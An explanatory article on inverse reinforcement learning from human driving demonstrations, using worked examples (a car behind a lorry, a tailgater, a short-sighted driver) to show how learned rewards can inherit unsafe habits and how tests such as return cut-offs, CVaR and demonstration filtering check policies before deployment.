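# Unsafe habits in rewards learned from human demonstrations, and how to check the resulting policy before deployment

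## How a machine learns a reward from human behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function gives each situation a number, which is higher the better things are going for the person. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in reverse, starting from a reward function and searching for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave IRL an early formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the largest published use is probably in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

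The method is most appealing when people can do a task but cannot say precisely what doing it well involves. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) said they could drive competently but could not write down a reward for good driving, which would need exact weights for following distance, speed, lane choice, distance from pedestrians and more. Demonstrations are easier to provide and inexpensive to collect. Car makers, for example, can learn from their own customers' driving, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. But those customers also tailgate, misjudge gaps and run late. A reward inferred from their driving can pass such habits on to a machine, and optimisation can make them more consistent than they were in any driver.

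### A car behind a lorry

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to the next, a starting state, a reward and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Take a car that has come up behind a slow lorry on a winding two-lane road. There are three states: behind the lorry, on clear road ahead of it, and in a collision, which ends the drive. Behind the lorry the driver can follow or overtake. Following leaves the car where it is. Overtaking, on a road where nobody can see past the next bend, succeeds nine times in ten and ends in a collision the tenth time. (Real roads are safer; round numbers keep the arithmetic short.)

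Let each step on clear road earn 1, each step behind the lorry 0.5, and a collision −50. These numbers are the task reward, the standard by which the people responsible for the car judge its driving. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. One run of a policy from start to finish is a rollout, and the total reward over a rollout is its return. Returns usually discount the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its face value, reward two steps away for 0.81, and so on. Clear road for ever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and a drive spent entirely behind the lorry is worth 5. Overtaking earns 0.5 for the current step and then, discounted once, nine chances in ten of 10 and one chance in ten of −50:

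0.5 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50)) = 4.1

So the best policy on this road is to follow. Researchers write Q(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Here Q(behind, follow) = 5 and Q(behind, overtake) = 4.1.

### Copying the driver or inferring the reward

Suppose the car's makers never write down the task reward and instead record someone driving this road. That person is the demonstrator. The usual term in the literature is "expert", which *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adopts as the convention, although the term implies that the person is competent.

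The simplest way to use the recording is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. If the driver overtook five times in a hundred, the cloned policy does so at about the same rate. It does not represent the driver's reasons for overtaking, and small errors can compound once the car drifts into situations missing from the recording. IRL first infers a reward from the recording, called the learned reward, and then computes a policy that maximises it.

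One reason to learn a reward rather than copy behaviour directly is that a reward can transfer to new settings. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir argue that a learner that knows the reward can compute a new policy when the environment changes. On a straight stretch where overtaking fails only once in a hundred attempts, overtaking is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × (9.9 − 0.5) = 8.96 under the task reward, and the best policy overtakes. A policy cloned on the winding road would keep following. Rawat and Rust cite an experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged robot. When the experimenters disabled two of its legs, an imitation method whose reward signal depended on the dynamics of the intact body failed completely, while a reward separated from those dynamics let the robot learn to crawl.

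IRL can also need less data than copying the demonstrator's actions. In a 128-by-128 grid world, Abbeel and Ng's IRL learner approached the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations. A policy that repeated the demonstrator's action in familiar cells and moved at random elsewhere needed far more. The conditions were favourable, though, because the demonstrator was optimal and the learner's features were sufficient to express the true reward.

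A second reason is that the machine may outperform the person. If the five overtakings were slips, a machine that optimises the right reward will not repeat them. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* reports policies significantly better than the demonstrated one, judged by the demonstrator's own preferences. An engineer can also inspect a reward, at least when it is a short list of weights, but it is less clear how useful this is. Abbeel and Ng found that their learned weights generally made intuitive sense, but their theoretical guarantee covers only the behaviour, not the weights.

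### Rewards as weighted features

Many methods write the reward as a weighted sum, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of measurable facts about the state, called features, and w is a list of their weights. Learning the reward then means finding w. The lorry example needs two features, speed (1 on clear road, 0.5 behind the lorry, 0 in a collision) and collision (1 or 0), and its task reward has weights w = (1, −50).

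With a reward of this form, a policy's expected return equals w·μ, where μ contains the policy's average discounted total for each feature. Following gives μ = (5, 0). Overtaking gives μ = (8.6, 0.09), so its return is 8.6 − 50 × 0.09 = 4.1, as before. If a policy's feature totals are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, its return is also within ε of the demonstrator's for any weights of bounded size. The learner can therefore do as well as the demonstrator without knowing the true weights.

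Abbeel and Ng turned this into an algorithm that alternates between two steps. The first finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. The second computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the set of policies. The algorithm stops when the margin falls below ε. Its performance guarantee depends on the list of features. If the true reward depends on something missing from that list, performance can fall short by an amount proportional to the largest error the omission causes in the reward. For example, a reward with no feature for cyclists is the same whether or not a cyclist is riding on the verge.

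### The noisily rational driver

Real drivers sometimes follow and sometimes overtake in what looks like the same situation. A learner that assumed perfect choice could explain such a record only by a driver exactly indifferent between the two actions. It needs a looser demonstrator model, meaning an assumption that links a person's reward to the actions they take. The usual one is noisily rational, or Boltzmann, choice:

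P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all available actions a′, and β measures how reliably the person picks actions with higher values. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on β and the difference between the actions' values, which here is 5 − 4.1 = 0.9. A driver with β = 0.5 follows the lorry with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.45)) = 0.61 and overtakes with probability 0.39. At β = 5 the probabilities are 0.989 and 0.011, and at β = 0 they are both 0.5.

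In this model, mistakes are random, and mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. Rawat and Rust explain that economists use the same formula but assume the person always picks the best action. The choices look random because the observer can't see some of the person's considerations. If a driver overtakes one time in ninety, the formula fits whether the cause was a lapse of attention or the need to get a passenger to hospital.

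The assumed value of β can change how the car behaves. Suppose a driver stays behind a lorry 61 times in 100 and overtakes the other 39. With β = 0.5, the learner infers a collision weight of about −50. With β = 5, it has to treat the nearly even split as near-indifference, and infers a weight of about −41. A car that optimises the second reward will overtake at a collision risk of 9 in 100, whereas the first reward would keep it behind the lorry.

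### Fitting the reward to the record

Even with a model of the demonstrator, the learner cannot narrow the possible rewards to one. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed because infinitely many rewards could explain the same behaviour. The main methods differ in how they handle this ambiguity.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used maximum entropy, a principle from statistics, to pick one answer. They considered all probability distributions over whole paths that match the demonstrator's feature totals, and took the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond the data. Under this distribution, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(reward of the path). The learner adjusts the weights until the model's feature totals equal the demonstrator's. Working with whole paths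 gives equally good routes equal probability, which the action-by-action formula can fail to do. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first turning, the action-by-action formula gives those two 25 per cent each and the third 50 per cent, while the path formula gives each a third. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On trips held back for testing, its most likely route shared 78.79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.38 per cent for a model based on travel time.

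On a road map, a left turn always leads where the map shows. When outcomes are random, however, maximising the entropy of whole paths introduces a bias towards risky actions, as Gleave and Toyer show, because path entropy includes the randomness of the world as well as the randomness in the driver's choices. In the lorry example, suppose only three rollouts are possible: following throughout (return 5), overtaking successfully (9.5) and overtaking into a collision (−44.5). Ziebart and colleagues' approximation for random outcomes, which assumes that the randomness has little effect on behaviour, weights each rollout by exp(return) times the chance of its outcome. Overtaking gets 0.9 × exp(9.5) plus a negligible term for the collision, or about 12,000, while following gets exp(5), or about 148. The model therefore predicts that a driver with the task reward will overtake 81 times as often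 as follow, although following has the higher expected return. A harsher collision penalty would barely change the prediction, since the collision term is already close to zero. Maximum causal entropy IRL, a later version, removes the bias by counting only the randomness in the driver's choices.

Bayesian IRL keeps all the candidate rewards and gives each a probability. Ramachandran and Amir start from a prior over rewards and multiply it by the probability of the recorded actions under each reward, using the noisily rational formula, to get a posterior. Suppose the learner thinks collision weights of −50 and −20 are equally likely beforehand and takes β to be 0.5. After ten recorded decisions to follow, −50 is about 12 times as probable as −20. The advantage of a posterior is that it shows how uncertain the learner still is. In one of Ramachandran and Amir's examples, a policy keeps returning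 to a state from which it may land in any of three places, and a high reward at any one of them would explain the behaviour. They also prove that the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward has the smallest expected shortfall from the best achievable return. Because this result concerns only the average, the policy may still have a small probability of a very bad outcome. The method's drawback is the amount of computation, since each candidate reward requires its own optimal policy.

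People can also compare rollouts instead of producing them. Someone watches two, A and B, and picks the better one, and the Bradley-Terry formula links the choice to the returns:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is the path formula of Ziebart and colleagues with the choice narrowed to two paths. Gleave and Toyer note that such questions can settle points that demonstrations leave open, but require more mental effort from the person answering. Comparisons also have a weakness, because the person judges what happened, not what might have happened. A judge who follows the formula and sees one drive behind the lorry (5) and one lucky overtaking (9.5) will prefer the overtaking about 99 times in 100. The answers will reflect the risk of overtaking only if the set includes some of the failures.

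### Three sources of fault

The demonstrator may want something the task forbids. The demonstrator's reward is the one the driver is actually pursuing. A driver who is late might value a collision at −20, while the task reward sets it at −50. Overtaking on the winding road is then worth 6.8, against 5 for staying behind the lorry, so the driver overtakes on purpose. IRL can recover this reward perfectly and still produce a dangerous car. Abbeel and Ng gave an extreme example in a highway simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style the driver's first priority was to avoid collisions, and in the "nasty" style it was to hit as many cars as possible. The learned weight on collisions was −0.0767 for nice and +0.2340 for nasty. The nasty policy scored higher on the collision feature than its demonstrator, 0.1332 against 0.1167. Abbeel and Ng's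 guarantee measures performance by the demonstrator's own reward, so it applies equally to both styles.

Other drivers want the right thing but act badly. One might share the full task reward, including the −50 for a collision, but overestimate how far ahead they can see round bends and believe that overtaking fails only once in a hundred attempts. On that belief overtaking is worth 8.96, so the driver overtakes. A learner that assumes the driver knows the true risk can explain regular overtaking only with a collision weight milder than −40, so it will infer that the driver hardly minds crashing. Allowing for noise helps little, because noise explains occasional random mistakes, whereas this driver makes the same mistake at every bend. More recordings only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong reward. In an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, Steinhardt and Evans give the everyday example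 of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed infers that they wanted a walk.

A driver with the right reward and sound judgement can still leave a record that fits several rewards. Compare the task reward with one that ignores collisions and charges 4.5 for crossing the centre line. Under this line reward, overtaking on the winding road is worth 0.5 − 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.1, the same as before. Noisily rational drivers with the two rewards would behave identically at every β, and no quantity of recordings from that road could tell them apart. Other roads can. Add a hard shoulder, so that the car can pass the lorry on the inside with the same one-in-ten risk of a collision, or take the straight stretch with its risk of one in a hundred:

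| Way of passing the lorry | Value if a collision costs 50 | Value if crossing the line costs 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Winding road, over the centre line | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Winding road, along the hard shoulder | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| Straight road, over the centre line | 8.96 | 4.91 |

Staying behind the lorry is worth 5 throughout. A car with the line reward would therefore pass on the shoulder, taking a risk the demonstrator always refused, and the recordings would have contained no sign of this. Gleave and Toyer describe the general problem that rewards can agree on everything the demonstrator did and differ only in states the demonstrator never visited.

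As the last row of the table suggests, recording the same driver on both roads is a partial remedy. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that behaviour in two environments determines the reward up to a constant if their transition probabilities differ enough. The proof assumes a known model of the demonstrator, and a separate theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot determine the reward without one.

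A learned reward can predict nearly all of a demonstrator's actions and still misrepresent what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve a goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the actions correctly, but a machine that optimised that reward would have no reason to reach the goal.

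## A careless driver in a simulator: comparing returns with the best policy

A reward like that can pass any test of prediction. A harder test is to optimise it and measure the resulting behaviour. Tripathi (2023), in *Breaking the Tie*, a master's thesis at the University of Colorado, proposed a check of this kind for machines that learn from users with individual preferences. The machine infers the user's reward, computes a policy from it, and runs that policy in a simulator alongside the best policy for the task. If the return from the user's policy falls too far below that of the best policy, the machine should not adopt it, though the acceptable gap is hard to set.

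### Preference as a tie-breaker

Tripathi's example is a commuter who wants coffee on the way to work. Two shops on different routes are equally far away and sell the same things at the same prices. Shop A plays loud music in the morning, so the commuter, who wants a calm start, goes to shop B. The task gives no reason to prefer either shop, so the commuter's preference breaks the tie. If the route past B were longer by a small amount δ, the commuter might still see the two as equivalent and choose B. If B were a very long detour, the choice would no longer be reasonable, and the machine should not learn from it.

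*Preference is a Tie-Breaker, A New Definition for Reinforcement Learning*, a related poster by Tripathi, Cao and Hayes, presents the idea more formally. Under its definition, preference can exist only between options whose expected rewards are equal, or so close that the person sees no difference, as with $1,000,000 and $1,000,001. Otherwise, the task reward determines the right choice, and departing from it is a mistake. A user's reward can then be identical to the task reward, admissible if it differs but its policy still meets a baseline of success, or inadmissible if its policy falls short of that baseline.

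Tripathi also assumes that the user knows the environment completely, so any difference between the two rewards must come from preference. A driver who overestimates how far they can see round bends breaks this assumption. The check can still reject that driver's policy, because it measures the policy's return regardless of what caused the behaviour. But it will accept a mistake as a preference if the mistake lowers the return only slightly. For example, if the commuter goes to shop B only because they have never heard of a slightly nearer shop, the machine will also go to shop B.

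### From demonstrations to a verdict

The procedure has five steps.

1. Learn the best policy for the task reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. On a small grid Tripathi used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q(s, a) values and corrects them after every move. In the driving simulator a neural network replaced the table.
2. Infer the user's reward from demonstrations by maximum entropy IRL.
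3. Compute the policy that maximises this learned reward.
4. Run both policies many times and record the return of each rollout.
5. Find the return that 95 per cent of the best policy's rollouts reach or exceed, and use it as the cut-off. A user policy whose returns lie above the cut-off is acceptable, and one whose returns lie below it is not. If the returns fall on both sides, keep only the trajectories above the cut-off and learn from those.

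The environment is random, so the same action can lead to different states, and even the best policy's returns vary and are sometimes low. Tripathi reasons that a user's preference should reduce returns by no more than bad luck can reduce the best policy's returns.

This changes the meaning of δ. In the coffee example, δ is how much worse the user's choice is than the best one. This corresponds to policy loss in the literature, which is the best achievable expected return minus the expected return of the policy under test. In step 5, the limit comes from the spread of the best policy's returns, which depends on how random the environment is. Suppose the direct route to work always takes 20 minutes. The cut-off is then 20 minutes, so a one-minute detour to a quiet shop fails. Now suppose the road is congested, and the direct route usually takes 20 minutes but exceeds 35 one morning in twenty.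 A trip with a detour that always takes 34 minutes now passes, even though the detour usually adds 14 minutes and the commuter's reason for taking it hasn't changed.

### Three users on a grid, two on a highway

The first environment is a grid of 5 by 5 cells. Reaching one cell earns +20 and ends the game, while reaching a bomb costs 3 and also ends it. A cell between two walls earns +1 without ending the game. The top row is lava, at −1 per cell, and every step carries a penalty. Tripathi generated demonstrations for three invented users:

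| User | Behaviour | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First | Reaches the +20 but skips the +1 | Acceptable |
| Second | Runs into the bomb | Unacceptable |
| Third | Collects both rewards but takes a longer path | Returns partly inside the bound |

For the third user, Tripathi kept only the trajectories that fell inside the bound and learned a policy from them. Heat maps of the cells visited show that this policy avoids a path that circled the bomb.

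The second environment is highway-env, a driving simulator with three lanes and randomly behaving traffic. The user's car earns +10 for surviving 30 time steps without a collision. The task reward also favours suitable speed, distance from other vehicles and few lane changes. Tripathi added noise to the vehicles' speeds and angular accelerations, recorded drives from keyboard control, and inferred rewards over nine features: six distances to neighbouring vehicles, speed, heading and collision. One driver sped, left too little space, overtook constantly and eventually crashed, and the returns fell outside the bound. Another sometimes sped or followed too closely but did not crash, and the returns fell partly inside the bound. According to the thesis, the policy showed no risky behaviour after learning only from the part inside.

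These results are plots for five hand-made users. The text gives no value for δ in either environment and no crash rate before or after filtering. The experiments show that the test can distinguish a driver who crashes from the best available driver, but anyone watching the recordings could do the same. The plots provide little evidence about the more important case of a careless driver who usually avoids crashing.

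### Why infer a reward when the task reward is known?

The first step of the procedure already produces the best policy, so an engineer could deploy that policy without using demonstrations, inferring a reward from them, or running the risk of copying a bad driver.

A defender of the tie-breaker view can reply that the user's reward decides among choices the task reward leaves open or nearly open. The first grid user gives up a reward of 1 and still collects the 20. If that user dislikes squeezing between walls, a robot that avoids it loses little reward and may be much more pleasant to work with. Inference also lets the machine apply the preference in places the user never demonstrated. Because the check runs the recovered policy, it can catch faults that the inference introduced, such as those from a wrong β, which inspecting the demonstrations would miss.

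One could act on this reply more directly by maximising the user's reward only among policies whose expected task return is within δ of the best, so that preference acts as a tie-breaker from the start. Tripathi's procedure maximises the user's reward without this restriction and checks the loss in task return afterwards.

Inference from demonstrations has a clearer purpose when the task reward is known but incomplete, because the demonstrations supply information the reward lacks. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) assume that the learner can observe the task reward but not the safety limits the demonstrators were respecting. Without a task reward, the comparison with the best policy is impossible, and a check needs bounds like those in the section on a single safe-driving demonstration.

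A known task reward can also be badly designed. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined rewards from published research on self-driving. For nine of them, they could compare a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination, and seven of the nine scored the crash higher. They also calculated how often a car could crash before each reward favoured leaving it parked. Even the strictest of the nine would favour driving over staying parked for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimated legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 do.

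The 5×5 grid looks lenient by the same calculation. Leaving out step penalties, a gamble with a 13 per cent chance of the +20 and an 87 per cent chance of the bomb has an expected return of about zero, the same as never playing. With a reward like that, the best policy may take risks that nobody would accept on a road, and the cut-off is based on that policy's returns.

### A three per cent chance of the bomb

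Even with a sound task reward, the cut-off can miss a rare disaster. Suppose 95 per cent of the best policy's rollouts return 14 or more, so that the cut-off is 14, and compare two recovered policies:

| | Policy that sometimes hits the bomb | Policy that never does |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | 18 in 97% of runs, −3 in 3% | 18 in 90% of runs, 13 in 10% |
| Mean return | 17.37 | 17.5 |
| 5th percentile | 18 | 13 |
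| Mean of the worst 5% | 5.4 | 13 |

The policy that sometimes hits the bomb passes because fewer than 5 per cent of its runs are bad and its 5th percentile is 18. The other policy fails, even though it has a higher mean and never hits the bomb. Tripathi plots whole distributions, so a careful viewer might notice a small bar at −3, but an automatic test at the 5th percentile would not detect it.

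A quantile used as a near-worst case is called Value at Risk (VaR). It marks where the tail of a distribution begins but doesn't measure how bad the outcomes in the tail are. If the bomb cost 3,000 instead of 3, the 5th percentile would still be 18, while the mean return would fall to about −73. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives a similar example with two controllers. The first never costs more than 3, while the second has a one-in-five chance of costing ten billion. The second still has the better VaR at the 30 per cent level, because its next-worst cost is 1.99, compared with 2 for the first.

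They recommend measures such as conditional Value at Risk (CVaR), which averages over the tail. At the 5 per cent level, CVaR is the mean result in the worst 5 per cent of cases (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024, *Risk-Aware Robotics*). The last row of the table shows this number, and it puts the two policies in the right order. International banking regulators replaced VaR with CVaR in their guidelines on market risk in 2014. It would be easy to do the same here by comparing the mean of the user policy's worst 5 per cent of results with that of the best policy. The comparison would still miss any disaster that didn't occur in the simulator. If a crash happens once in a thousand rollouts, there is a 90 per cent chance that a hundred rollouts will not include one.

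### Dropping the crashes and keeping the tailgating

When a user's returns fall on both sides of the cut-off, the procedure discards the bad trajectories and learns from the rest, which can make a dangerous habit look safe.

Suppose a driver always tailgates, and five of their 100 drives end in a crash. A crash returns −50, a tailgating drive without a crash returns 12 because it saves time, and a drive at a safe distance returns 10. Tailgating therefore returns 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × (−50) = 8.9 on average, which is worse than keeping a safe distance. With a cut-off of 9, the filter removes the five crashes and keeps the other 95 drives, which have an average return of 12. The filtered data still contains the tailgating but no longer includes the crashes it led to.

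A policy cloned from the 95 drives will still tailgate and will crash about as often as before. An IRL learner that estimates the risks of the road from the same drives will estimate that following closely is harmless. If the learner has an accurate simulator instead, no policy could reproduce the drives, because they combine tiny gaps with no collisions. To fit them, the learner has to keep raising both the reward for closeness and the penalty for collisions, but it never matches both the gaps and the lack of collisions.

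Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, analysed this problem for methods that learn from runs with high returns. In their smallest example, an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or gamble. One of the gambles gives a reward of 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. If the learner copies the runs that earned exactly 1, a third of them are lucky gambles, so the copied policy gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, and more data does not help. To fix this, they group runs by what the agent did, ignoring differences due to luck, and give every run its group's average return. All 100 tailgating drives would then score 8.9, below the 10 for safe driving. With this change, their agent earned the full 1.0 on the gambling task, where the ordinary method averaged −0.02.

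The filter worked better on Tripathi's grid, possibly because the path around the bomb was also longer, so step penalties would have lowered the returns of even the runs that avoided the bomb. A shortcut past the bomb would have been a harder test. The highway reward also includes a term that rewards distance from other vehicles, so it may penalise a tailgater who never crashes. How well this works depends on the weight of that term, which the thesis does not report.

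Another approach is to keep the failures and learn from them. Prabhakar and Billard (2021), in *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, mark every point in a failed run as unsafe, then relax the mark on points that also occur in successful runs. The points still marked should be the cause of the failure. In a simulation with a single obstacle, the method recovered the unsafe region without being told where the obstacle was. Tailgating would be hard for this method to identify as unsafe, because the lucky drives and the crashes pass through the same short gaps. Prabhakar and Billard also give successful runs a lower safety score the closer they came to the obstacle, and for the tailgater that score would matter more than whether the drive ended in a crash.

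### Filtering demonstrations by quality

Researchers working on robot arms have recently looked for better signs of a bad demonstration than failure. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) started with demonstrations that had all succeeded, though some used methods that a robot could not repeat reliably, such as picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl. They trained a policy on all the demonstrations, ran it, and trained a classifier to tell states in successful rollouts from states in failed ones. They then discarded the demonstrations that the classifier rated as likely to fail and trained a new policy on the rest. In simulation, this raised success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points on average. On one task, fitting a square nut over a peg, success rose from 79.9 to 94.4 per cent.

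For the tailgater, this method has an advantage over dropping crashes. If the first policy crashes while following closely, the classifier can learn to associate short gaps with failure and also reject the drives that followed closely without crashing. But crashes have to be common enough to appear in the rollouts. If a policy crashes one time in twenty, ten rollouts have a 60 per cent chance of containing no crash. Chen and colleagues add that the method may not work if the first policy never succeeds, and that filtering can narrow the range of states the final policy has learned to handle.

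Other methods need less computation because they score the demonstrations without running a policy. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks them with a spectral measure, and policies trained on the filtered data outperformed those trained on the mixed data. *Learning from the Best* (2026) favours smooth movement. A practised tailgater may drive very smoothly, and the paper acknowledges that a smooth demonstration can still be a poor one. It also assumes that someone has already removed the failed runs.

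Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, tested seven such scores on a simulated pick-and-place task after deliberately adding faults to 40 per cent of the demonstrations. When the faults were mostly shaky movements or early endings, filtering with the best score restored almost all the lost performance. Filtering recovered much less when the fault was that the gripper opened halfway to the goal. In that case, a policy trained on clean data succeeded 62.7 per cent of the time, and one trained on the contaminated data succeeded 36.0 per cent of the time. The best filter, which compared the arm's path with the paths in similar demonstrations, raised success to 48.0 per cent. None of the scores based only on actions helped, and the faulty demonstrations tended to get better smoothness scores than the clean ones.

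Bedi's explanation is that shakiness averages out over many demonstrations, while the same wrong action at the same moment does not. Tailgating is the second kind of fault. The experiment used one simple simulator and three random seeds, so the exact percentages are provisional. The experiment also shows that detecting bad demonstrations is different from repairing the policy. Another score was nearly as good as the best one at spotting the dropped objects, but the policy trained on the demonstrations it selected succeeded only 37.3 per cent of the time.

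Some methods avoid discarding whole demonstrations. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) gives less weight to segments that contain a mistake and keeps the rest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) keeps every demonstration but requires an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. The learner rules out any reward under which a demonstrator would be worse than declared. The limit is similar to δ, but it helps find an unknown reward, while δ tests a policy against a known one. The guarantees depend on the limits being correct. If someone declares the tailgater nearly optimal, the learner may rule out the true reward.

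### Limits on single features

A return adds everything together, so saving time can offset following too closely. Tripathi suggests thresholds for individual features as future work. A rule that the car must stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front would reject all 100 of the tailgater's drives, including the 95 that ended well. It could also be applied to part of a drive, unlike a threshold on the total return. The rule would need exceptions, for instance when another car cuts in, and it protects only against dangers someone has thought to measure.

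Someone also has to choose the limit. *DRIVE* (2025) learns soft limits from the movements of expert drivers, treating more frequent movements as more acceptable. If the experts habitually follow too closely, the limit can allow that too. Learned limits may also depend on the vehicle. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), learning constraints from safe demonstrations recovers the states from which failure is unavoidable. For a car approaching a tree, that means the tree plus the region in which it is too late to avoid it. This region is larger for a car with weaker brakes, so a limit learned from one car may be too permissive for another.

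Two recent systems for personalised driving let safety margins vary with the user. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recorded thirty people in a simulator and trained a policy that adapts to each driver's habits and to conversational requests such as "I'm in a rush". Its reward includes limits on time to collision, steering and acceleration, but a language model helps to set those limits according to the request and the situation. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the user a slider for aggressiveness. It learns from pairs of driving examples, using a rule that scores an example as more aggressive when the car is faster or, within 20 metres of another vehicle, closer to it. The paper defines driving style as variation within safety standards, but the rule treats a shorter gap only as a more aggressive style. A minimum gap that the slider could not change would have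 to be set separately from the user's preferences.

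## A short-sighted demonstrator read as a rational one

Tripathi's comparison requires a task reward. Engineers who don't have one depend on the learned reward, whose accuracy depends on the model of the demonstrator used to infer it. The usual model assumes that people plan well and make only random mistakes. Many people instead make the same mistake repeatedly, such as giving too little weight to the future.

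Suppose a driver reaches a petrol station with fuel for five more steps. Stopping costs 1 now, and running out costs 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, running out counts as 10 × 0.59 = 5.9, so a far-sighted driver would stop. This driver's discount factor is 0.5, so running out counts as only 0.31, less than the cost of stopping, and they drive on. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would infer from this that running out costs the driver less than about 1.7. At the next station, the tank is one step from empty and a queue has raised the cost of stopping to 3. The driver stops, because running out now counts as 10 × 0.5 = 5. A car that uses the learned reward and a discount factor of 0.9 counts running out as 1.5 at most, so it drives on.

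A short-sighted demonstrator can also make the learned car too timid. Suppose overtaking the lorry causes a collision 5% of the time. To a far-sighted driver, overtaking is then worth 6.8 and following is worth 5. A driver with a discount factor of 0.5 stays behind, because the collision would come at once and the clear road comes later. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers from this choice that the collision penalty is above 90, when it is actually 50. The direction of the error depends on whether the harm or the benefit comes late.

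Testing the learned reward on more decisions of the same kind would not expose either error. The petrol reward correctly predicts that the driver will pass every station when five steps of fuel are left, and it fails only when the fuel level or the queue changes.

### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied such errors by writing each bias as a change to a single equation. The Bellman equation gives the value of a state to someone who plans perfectly:

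V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

For each action, the planner adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value of the next state, averages over the possible next states, and then takes the best action. A computer finds V by starting from a guess and applying the right-hand side until the numbers settle. Changing one part of the equation gives a planner with a particular bias:

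| Part changed | Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Noise | Chooses by the noisily rational formula |
| Probabilities P | Illusion of control | Raises each probability to a power n and rescales, so a large n makes the likeliest outcome seem certain |
| Probabilities P | Optimism or pessimism | Inflates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| Reward r | Prospect bias | Feels gains and losses on a logarithmic scale, with an extra weight on losses |
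| Sum of present and future reward | Extremal | Cares about the most intense moment, not the total |
| Discounting | Short sight | Uses a lower γ, or plans only a few steps ahead |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

On the winding road, for example, overtaking succeeds with probability 0.9. A driver with an illusion of control of n = 2 squares the probabilities of success and collision and rescales them, which gives 0.988 for success and 0.012 for a collision. The driver then values overtaking at 8.8, although its true value is 4.1. This driver resembles the one in the introduction who overestimates how far they can see.

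Chan and colleagues simulated the human demonstrators because experimenters can't assign a bias to a real person or look up that person's true reward. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions, where every action led to one of two possible next states. Leaving any of three states earned a reward, and each reward had four possible values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The learner observed up to 30 steps of behaviour and computed the exact posterior over the candidates, so none of its errors came from approximation. It was scored by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, where lower is better. A learner that ignores the behaviour and treats all 64 candidates as equally likely scores ln 64 = 4.16.

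### What short sight can reveal

When the learner knew the person's bias exactly, it often inferred rewards better from biased people than from rational ones. Every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting that gave better inference than perfect rationality. With 30 steps of behaviour, one level of optimism gave the best inference. A person who treats all possible outcomes as almost equally likely came second, and a noisily rational person with β = 10 came third. These were the best settings of each bias, and many other settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones.

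A rational person may do the same thing under many different rewards. On the winding road, a rational driver follows the lorry whether the penalty for a collision is 50 or 60, so the recording cannot show which it is. A noisily rational driver with β = 0.5 overtakes 39 per cent of the time if the penalty is 50 and 29 per cent of the time if it is 60. With enough recordings, the penalty can be inferred from how often the driver overtakes. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems rational behaviour carries no information about the reward, while noisily rational behaviour identifies it completely.

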